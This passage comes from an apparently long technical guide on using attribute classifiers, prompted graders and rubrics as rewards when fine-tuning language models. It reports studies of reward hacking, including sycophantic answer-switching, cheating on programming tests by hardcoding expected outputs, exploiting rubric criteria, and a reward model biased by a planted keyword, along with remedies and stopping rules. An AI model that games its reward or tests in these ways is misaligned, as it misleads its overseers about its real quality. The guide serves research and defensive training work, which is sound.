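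Larger proxies and more training data allowed more optimisation before the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited its proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Only these two sizes were tested, so the result is weak evidence about larger policies.

Later work supports the general pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and derived a law that also includes the amount of preference data and explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. Using a classifier only to label pairs for DPO is therefore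 unlikely to avoid the problem. None of these studies used an attribute classifier. The curve for one probably has the same shape, but its peak may be in a different position.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

An accurate reward can also fail by giving nearly the same score to all the texts that the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, regardless of the gap between the two scores. If a reward gives 0.981 to a good text and 0.980 to a bad one, the order is right but the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

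Training is provably slow when the reward varies little across the policy's own outputs. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of the reward over those outputs to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold.

To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with six rewards, using another reward model as the true standard. Five rewards came from ordinary training. The sixth was the true standard with its scores squeezed together. It still ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It improved true quality more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Even the unaltered true standard, with a variance of 0.26, was slower in the first two epochs than one of the imperfect rewards. Across the six rewards, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of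 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on existing test pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards, one of which was designed to show the effect of low variance.

Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect rewards and sometimes fell. Rewards that were accurate on existing test pairs but not on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

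This helps explain why attribute classifiers' softmax scores often make weak rewards. Toxicity classifiers give most ordinary text nearly the same score. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, the softmax reward barely changed Llama 2. The variance also depends on the policy, so a classifier that works well for one model may be nearly useless for another that seldom writes text near the boundary between classes.

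### Remedies compared

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies in the same three settings. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing programming tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code.

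| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO, ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO, auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

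Every remedy helped, but only the auditor caused almost no loss of helpfulness. But the auditor is the team's own method, and the team may have tuned it more carefully than the other remedies.

### KL limits and bounded rewards

A KL penalty slows exploitation without making the reward more accurate. In the opening example, raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts false alarms from 48% of outputs to 22%, but it also cuts outputs with the style from 46% to 21%. Gao and colleagues found much the same in practice. Their KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

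A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are not exponentially rare. If some text has a mistaken score of 1,000, writing it once in 1,000 outputs adds a point to the average reward. With heavy tails, such texts are common enough that writing them more often adds little KL divergence, and the amount added shrinks towards zero as the scores grow. The policy can then get a very high reward while being no better than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty is enough to prevent this.

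The two preference reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found a string that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the language model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence. Nobody seems to have run this test on an attribute classifier's logits. The test is unnecessary for a bounded reward, since a distribution with an upper limit has no heavy upper tail.

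Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of limiting the reward when training Gemma2-2B with PPO. Their own method is

shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an output from the reference model for the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1, and changes fastest when the two outputs are about equally good. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model to the original, after a correction for length. The best checkpoint is the saved version with the highest win rate on test prompts.

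| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Shaping the reward prevented the collapse but did not improve the best model. Monitoring quality and stopping training in time could have worked as well with the unchanged reward. Clipping failed, probably because its limits rose with the policy's scores. No reward hacking appeared in this set-up when GRPO replaced PPO, so the benefit of shaping may be specific to PPO.

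An attribute classifier's softmax score is bounded, but subtracting a reference score before applying the softmax could still help. If the reference model's text typically has log odds of −4, the slope of the softmax curve at that point is only 0.018. Subtraction raises the slope for a typical text to 0.25, about 14 times as steep, which would give the policy a stronger signal early in training. Bounding cannot remove ordinary false alarms, however, and in the opening example half the flagged text lacked the style even though the reward never exceeded 1.

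### Ensembles

Ensembles can remove false alarms if the classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers have the error rates from the opening example and the reward requires both to flag a text. If their errors are independent, both flag 81% of texts with the style and 0.25% of the rest, so 94% of flagged texts have the style. If they make the same mistakes, only 49% of flagged texts have the style, the same as with one classifier.

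Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that real ensembles fall in between. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. These had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but two built from different pretrained models gave their highest scores to different outputs, out of 16, more than half the time. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and 90% for ensembles whose members came from different pretrained models.

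The ensembles did not fix errors that all their members shared. When models were trained for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. A summarisation policy doubled the length of its summaries. The ensembles also helped little in the task closest to attribute classification, where classifiers judged whether a summary was faithful to its source. Every member rewarded short summaries that left out numbers.

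*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that when the errors of an ensemble's members are unbiased, the quality lost to reward errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so four times as many members halve the loss. Adding members doesn't remove a bias they share. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others still scored responses containing a planted keyword above matching responses without it 96.8% of the time. Five formality classifiers trained on GYAFC would probably all reward the same capitals and punctuation, so an ensemble for formality should combine classifiers trained on different datasets with different labelling rules.

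### Retraining on the policy's outputs

Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs directly addresses the problem that this text is unfamiliar to it. Under Gao's formula, dividing a run into k equal stages and retraining the reward model before each one adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes the constants stay the same in each stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

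A single round of retraining may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* added about 15,000 pairs illustrating known exploits to the roughly 30,000 already in the counselling model's training data. Test accuracy hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after). The new policy again improved at first and then got worse, and most of its exploits were new. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, retraining did better than the KL penalty or the ensemble against all three kinds of exploit, so it seems worthwhile even though it leaves other errors for the policy to exploit.

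Before training starts, a team could do a small version of this check on an attribute classifier by having people label 100 reference-model outputs that the classifier flagged. In the opening example, about half would lack the style, so the team would know that the classifier was unsuitable despite its 95% accuracy. Repeating the check during training would show whether new kinds of false alarm were making up more of the flagged outputs.

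### Independent judges and audits

A separate judge model shows when to stop training, but it is less reliable if it was trained on the same labels as the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and with a general language model that was not trained on them. Evaluation with the general model revealed more reward hacking.

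Audits try to detect exploits directly. Beigi's method first trains a "hacker" model to raise the reward while evading an auditor, a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and learns to tell the hacker's exploits from good answers. In ordinary training, the method then multiplies the reward by the auditor's estimate of how likely the answer is to be genuine. A hacker trained only on programming tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic, another case of exploitation spreading to a context where the reward did not apply.

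The evolving-penalties method, which needs no hacker, has a language model read 32 of the policy's outputs with their scores every five training steps and describe any suspicious habit that the reward seems to favour. A second model checks every new output for the listed habits, and the reward drops by 0.5 points for each one found. After 200 steps, the counselling policy scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 without penalties. For stories, the scores were 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the main counselling results, which could have favoured the method, but a different judge found a similar gap. Unlike Fu's reward shaping, the method also raised the best score reached during training. However, it can only penalise habits that have already appeared.

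Other audits examine the reward model before training or the policy afterwards. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible exploits from 50 pairs of responses. Fine-tuning reward models on data built from these exploits made the models more resistant to superficial cues. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's outputs before and after training, reconstructs a reward that would explain the difference, and splits that reward into features people can inspect. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and the features identified exploitative outputs with over 90% precision. But the method needs some known examples of the exploit to start from. OpenAI's goblin audit had the same limitation, since it compared outputs with and without two words that people had already noticed.

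## Choosing between a custom and an off-the-shelf classifier

Teams have sometimes chosen a classifier for reasons largely unrelated to its quality as a reward. De Langis and colleagues, for example, trained their own because they wanted to compare reinforcement learning with PPLM, which needs a classifier that takes Llama 2's hidden states as input. Rafailov and colleagues, by contrast, switched from one downloaded sentiment classifier to another after finding the first one's scores inaccurate. For a team that only wants a good reward, the most important considerations are whether the classifier learned from text like the policy's outputs and whether its labels match the team's goal.

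### Custom models with borrowed labels

A custom classifier can still be trained on the wrong kind of text or on labels that don't capture the intended quality. Ziegler and colleagues trained their own sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews, and it rewarded stories for sounding like reviews. De Langis's custom formality classifier was trained on GYAFC, where "formal" often means little more than correct spelling and punctuation. Training a new classifier on an existing dataset keeps the dataset's faults. The main advantage of a custom classifier is that the team can collect its own labels on its own model's outputs.

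Off-the-shelf classifiers carry the same risk, which can be hard to notice from their names. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's toxicity score with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of Congress. Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold, even though "toxic" and "uncivil" sound like nearly the same thing.

The other differences are more practical:

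| Consideration | Custom | Off-the-shelf | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of labels | Often thousands of labels | None | 5,000 human choices were enough for Ziegler's happy stories |
| Memory and speed | Depends on the model chosen | Downloads are often small, and services add waiting time | Hugging Face's toxicity reward had 125 million parameters, de Langis's classifiers 7 billion |
| Logits and hidden states | Both available | Both from a download, usually neither from a service | Hugging Face's training went most smoothly with raw logits |
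| Control over versions | Full | Full for a download, none for most services | Updates to Perspective nearly halved the number of "toxic" test prompts |
| Outside scrutiny | Usually none | Sometimes a great deal | Hartmann's review covers 241 papers on Perspective |
| Comparability with earlier work | Poor | Good while the same version is available | Perspective closes on 31 December 2026 |

A custom classifier can build on a large model without using much extra memory or computation. The fine-tuning program already runs the reference model on every text to calculate the KL penalty, so a small classifier can take that model's hidden states as input. This works only if training the classifier left the reference model's parameters unchanged.

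A team can also make up for the lack of logits by converting a two-class probability p back into log odds with log[p/(1 − p)], provided the service doesn't round. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to log odds of 6.9 and 9.2, but rounding to two decimals turns both into 1.00.

### A custom judge for literary style

Labels can also take little work to collect when they already exist in another form. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to write stories in the style of Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy or Mark Twain. Their reward needed to measure how similar two passages were in style, and they could get the labels from library records of who wrote each book.

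Four off-the-shelf embedding models barely separated authors. With GTE-large, the model eventually chosen, two passages by the same author had an average similarity of 0.720, and two by different authors 0.664. After fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs of passages, the averages were 0.679 and 0.273. The test authors did not appear in the training pairs, so the model had learned to tell apart authors it had not seen.

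Pairs of original passages had a target of 1 if they came from two books by the same author and 0 if the authors were different. For targets in between, a language model rewrote a fraction of the sentences in each passage, r₁ in one and r₂ in the other. The target was

((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))²

rounded to one decimal. Pairs by the same author supplied the targets above 0.5, and pairs by different authors those below. This seems to work backwards for different authors. If the language model rewrote 40% of one passage and 50% of the other, the target is 0.4. If it rewrote 70% of both, the target falls to 0.1, although the two passages now share more of the language model's own style.

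During GRPO, the style score made up 60% of the reward, a language model's grade for story quality made up 30%, and having the right length and ending made up 10%. The four trained models, each with 8 billion parameters, averaged a style score of 0.893, compared with 0.516 for GPT-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training.

The same judge supplied both the reward and these scores, and no human readers checked them. The Austen model's average of 0.984 is suspiciously high. On the scale used for the results, a score of 1 corresponds to the 75th percentile of genuine same-author pairs, so most real pairs would score lower. The average may be high partly because the program compared each story with a passage from one target book, while the genuine pairs came from different books. The model may also have learned to reuse Austen's vocabulary, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that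 the judge may still respond to word choice and subject matter. They give no scores for the 8-billion-parameter model before GRPO, so the reward's contribution is unclear.

### Prompting a large model to grade

A team can also skip classifier training and ask a large language model whether a text has the property. The team writes the definition and can change it in minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when a policy changes often, the distinctions are too subtle for a small classifier, labelled examples are scarce, or good, explained labels matter more than speed. It describes two downloadable models that take a written policy and a text and return a label with reasoning.

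The accompanying report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the prompted models, which can also be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to decide which content a similar reasoning model should examine. When the two models had to apply several policies to a text at once, they got every label right for only 46.3% and 43.6% of texts. GPT-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model, did so for 43.2%. These low scores are a reason to ask about one property at a time.

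### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy down into yes-or-no statements, called propositions, and used the answers as a reward. They wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without moralising, and to answer harmless ones. Their propositions included "Response contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A large language model judges whether each proposition is true of a reply, and the reward uses the probability it gives to "yes", which produces a graded score.

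It also multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how well a reply fits each of five broader classes, from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from a preference reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of these probabilities, and the w's are weights. There are about 20 probabilities for each type of request.

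To fit the weights, a language model wrote four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply that complies. The rules determine which reply should rank higher, and fitting minimises the average of

max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

If the helpfulness model gives 1.0 to a polite refusal and 1.4 to a judgmental one, the loss is 1.4 because the worse reply scores higher. Suppose the probability of judgmental language is 0.02 for the polite refusal and 0.90 for the judgmental one. Giving that probability a weight of −2 changes the totals to 0.96 and −0.40, and the loss falls to zero because the better reply now scores more than 1 point higher. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request were enough.

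To measure the graders' accuracy, the researchers labelled every proposition for 518 replies. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time, and three smaller ones 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. The smallest grader's score was below the 50% expected from guessing on evenly split yes-or-no questions. The researchers had used the same labels to tune the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new replies may be somewhat lower.

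Team members who did not know which model had written which reply then compared three versions of the chatbot:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model clearly beats the one with human labels, but its lead of 1.3 over the helpfulness-only model is only about one standard error. The difference between those two is clearer on 790 unsafe requests from real users. A moderation classifier rated 95.9% of the rule-based model's replies as safe, compared with 73.7% for the helpfulness-only model and 99.0% for the one with human labels.

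Human labels did better on tone. In tests of smaller policies, the model trained on human labels refused in the ideal style 93.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the one trained with rule-based rewards, even though the rule-based graders did the scoring. Style also depended heavily on the weights in the rule-based reward. With hand-set weights, only 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style, but multiplying those weights by ten raised this to 67.5%. Mu and colleagues expect rule-based rewards to be harder to apply to subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is well written.

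### Rubric rewards in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers call such a list of criteria a rubric and usually write a separate one for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained with a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written from the reference answer raised the score to 35.9%. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, so much of the rubrics' benefit came from the expert information in the reference answers.

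In a related experiment, one rubric for all prompts did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Tailoring to the prompt may matter less for formality, whose definition barely changes between prompts.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to style in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. One rubric rewards plain, restrained storytelling and penalises any hint of "AI-speak". Their model's average over seven writing, emotional-intelligence and instruction-following tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but their only evidence that it can control particular styles is sample outputs. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit the criteria. The team studied outputs with unusually high rewards to identify these exploits and added a rubric to counter them, which made longer training possible.

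How much a policy exploits its grader depends heavily on the grader, and an inexpensive test before training can predict large differences. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) first compared several graders with the majority vote of three leading models, using the policy's own answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the vote on 92.1% of criteria, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. They then trained a policy with each grader and, every 25 steps, checked the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

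A good grader could not make up for incomplete rubrics. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three leading models rated the trained policy above the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but rated the original higher on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for avoiding faults.

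*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends writing criteria as objective items that each cover one point, because wrongly accepting a bad answer often harms training more than wrongly rejecting a good one. *RUBAS* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with a human-revised version on 200 training examples and found the human version generally stricter. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates exploitation of the rubric and repairs it before training.

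### A worked choice for customer service

Suppose an electricity company wants its chatbot's replies to be formal and non-toxic. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure would be the same with real ones.

The team first defines "formal" and "toxic". Formal replies use full sentences and no slang, but may contain contractions. Condescending replies count as toxic, but quoting a customer's insult doesn't. The team then takes 400 real customer messages, has the chatbot write one reply to each, and asks two people to label every reply, with a third settling disagreements. One reply per message is best because replies to the same message tend to share the same errors.

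If a classifier has an error rate p, the standard error of an estimate from n replies is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% margin of error, multiply by 1.96. With p at 5%:

| Replies labelled | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points |
| 200 | ±3.0 points |
| 400 | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 1,825 | ±1.0 point |

Four hundred labels are enough to distinguish a classifier with a 5% error rate from one with 15%, but not reliably from one with 6%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

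The team tests three formality scorers on the 400 replies, 250 of which people labelled formal. The first is a downloaded classifier trained on GYAFC. The second is a small custom classifier trained on 3,000 other replies that the team had people label. The third is a prompted model.

| Scorer | Total errors | Informal replies accepted | Share of accepted replies that are informal |
|---|---|---|---|
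| Downloaded | 60 (15%) | 44 | 16% |
| Custom | 24 (6%) | 10 | 4% |
| Prompted | 20 (5%) | 9 | 4% |

The last column matters most, because training favours every reply that the scorer accepts, including the informal ones. This rules out the downloaded classifier.

The prompted model's lead over the custom classifier could easily be chance. Both scored the same replies, so the difference between them depends only on the replies that one got right and the other got wrong. If the custom classifier alone was wrong on 14 and the prompted model alone on 10, the difference is 4, with a standard error of √24, or about 4.9. The team picks the custom classifier because it is much faster. If the team had not already had the 3,000 labels, the prompted model would have been the better choice.

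The random sample is of little use for toxicity. If none of the 400 replies is toxic, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% (roughly 3 divided by 400), and the team has no toxic replies to test with. The team therefore instructs the chatbot to write 150 contemptuous replies and has people confirm the labels. A downloaded toxicity classifier catches only 60 of them, mainly those with insults, and misses remarks such as "As I have now explained twice". The prompted model catches 138 and wrongly flags few of the ordinary replies, so the team uses it for toxicity. The model only has to output yes or no, which keeps the cost down.

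A reward made of these two scores alone would favour a courteous reply that answers nothing. As Mu and colleagues did, the team adds them to an existing helpfulness score h:

R = h + 2 × min(f, 0.8) − 4t

where f is the formality score and t the toxicity score. The limit of 0.8 removes the incentive to write like a legal contract.

| Reply | h | f | t | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer, fairly formal | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 2.46 |
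| Clear answer, chatty | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| Very formal, answers nothing | −0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| Clear answer, condescending | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Before training, the team should check that the reward ranks several replies to the same message the way people would, and adjust the weights if it doesn't. This matters particularly for GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward between those replies.

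For evaluation, the team uses a separate judge, a model from another developer that is not used in the reward. It reads the whole conversation and picks which of two replies a customer would rather receive. The judge does not see the definitions or the scores, because Mahmoud's results show that judges that follow the rubric can overlook a general decline. People also read a sample, since two language models may make the same mistakes.

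The team sets its stopping rule before training starts. Every 50 steps, the judge compares the current policy with the original chatbot on 400 messages held out of training. The standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 points, so a small dip could be noise. Training stops if the win rate is at least 5 points below its best value at two checks in a row. At each check, people also label 100 replies that the custom classifier accepts as formal. About 4 should be informal. Training also stops if 10 or more are, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

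A short trial run cannot replace these checks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* observed exploitation of a planted bias in six settings, starting anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the habit favoured by the bias was already common in good answers. The training reward can also keep rising while quality falls. In Mahmoud's medical run with GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

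Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign for teams that cannot run a judge at every check. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the program measures how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked. Teams can use the gap to help decide when to stop training, but not to detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

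When training ends, the team keeps the version with the highest win rate and tests it on 400 new messages. Reusing the earlier messages would overstate the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. *Autorubric* (2026), for example, reports that a rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on the same 81 prompts used to choose the version, so the true gain may be smaller.
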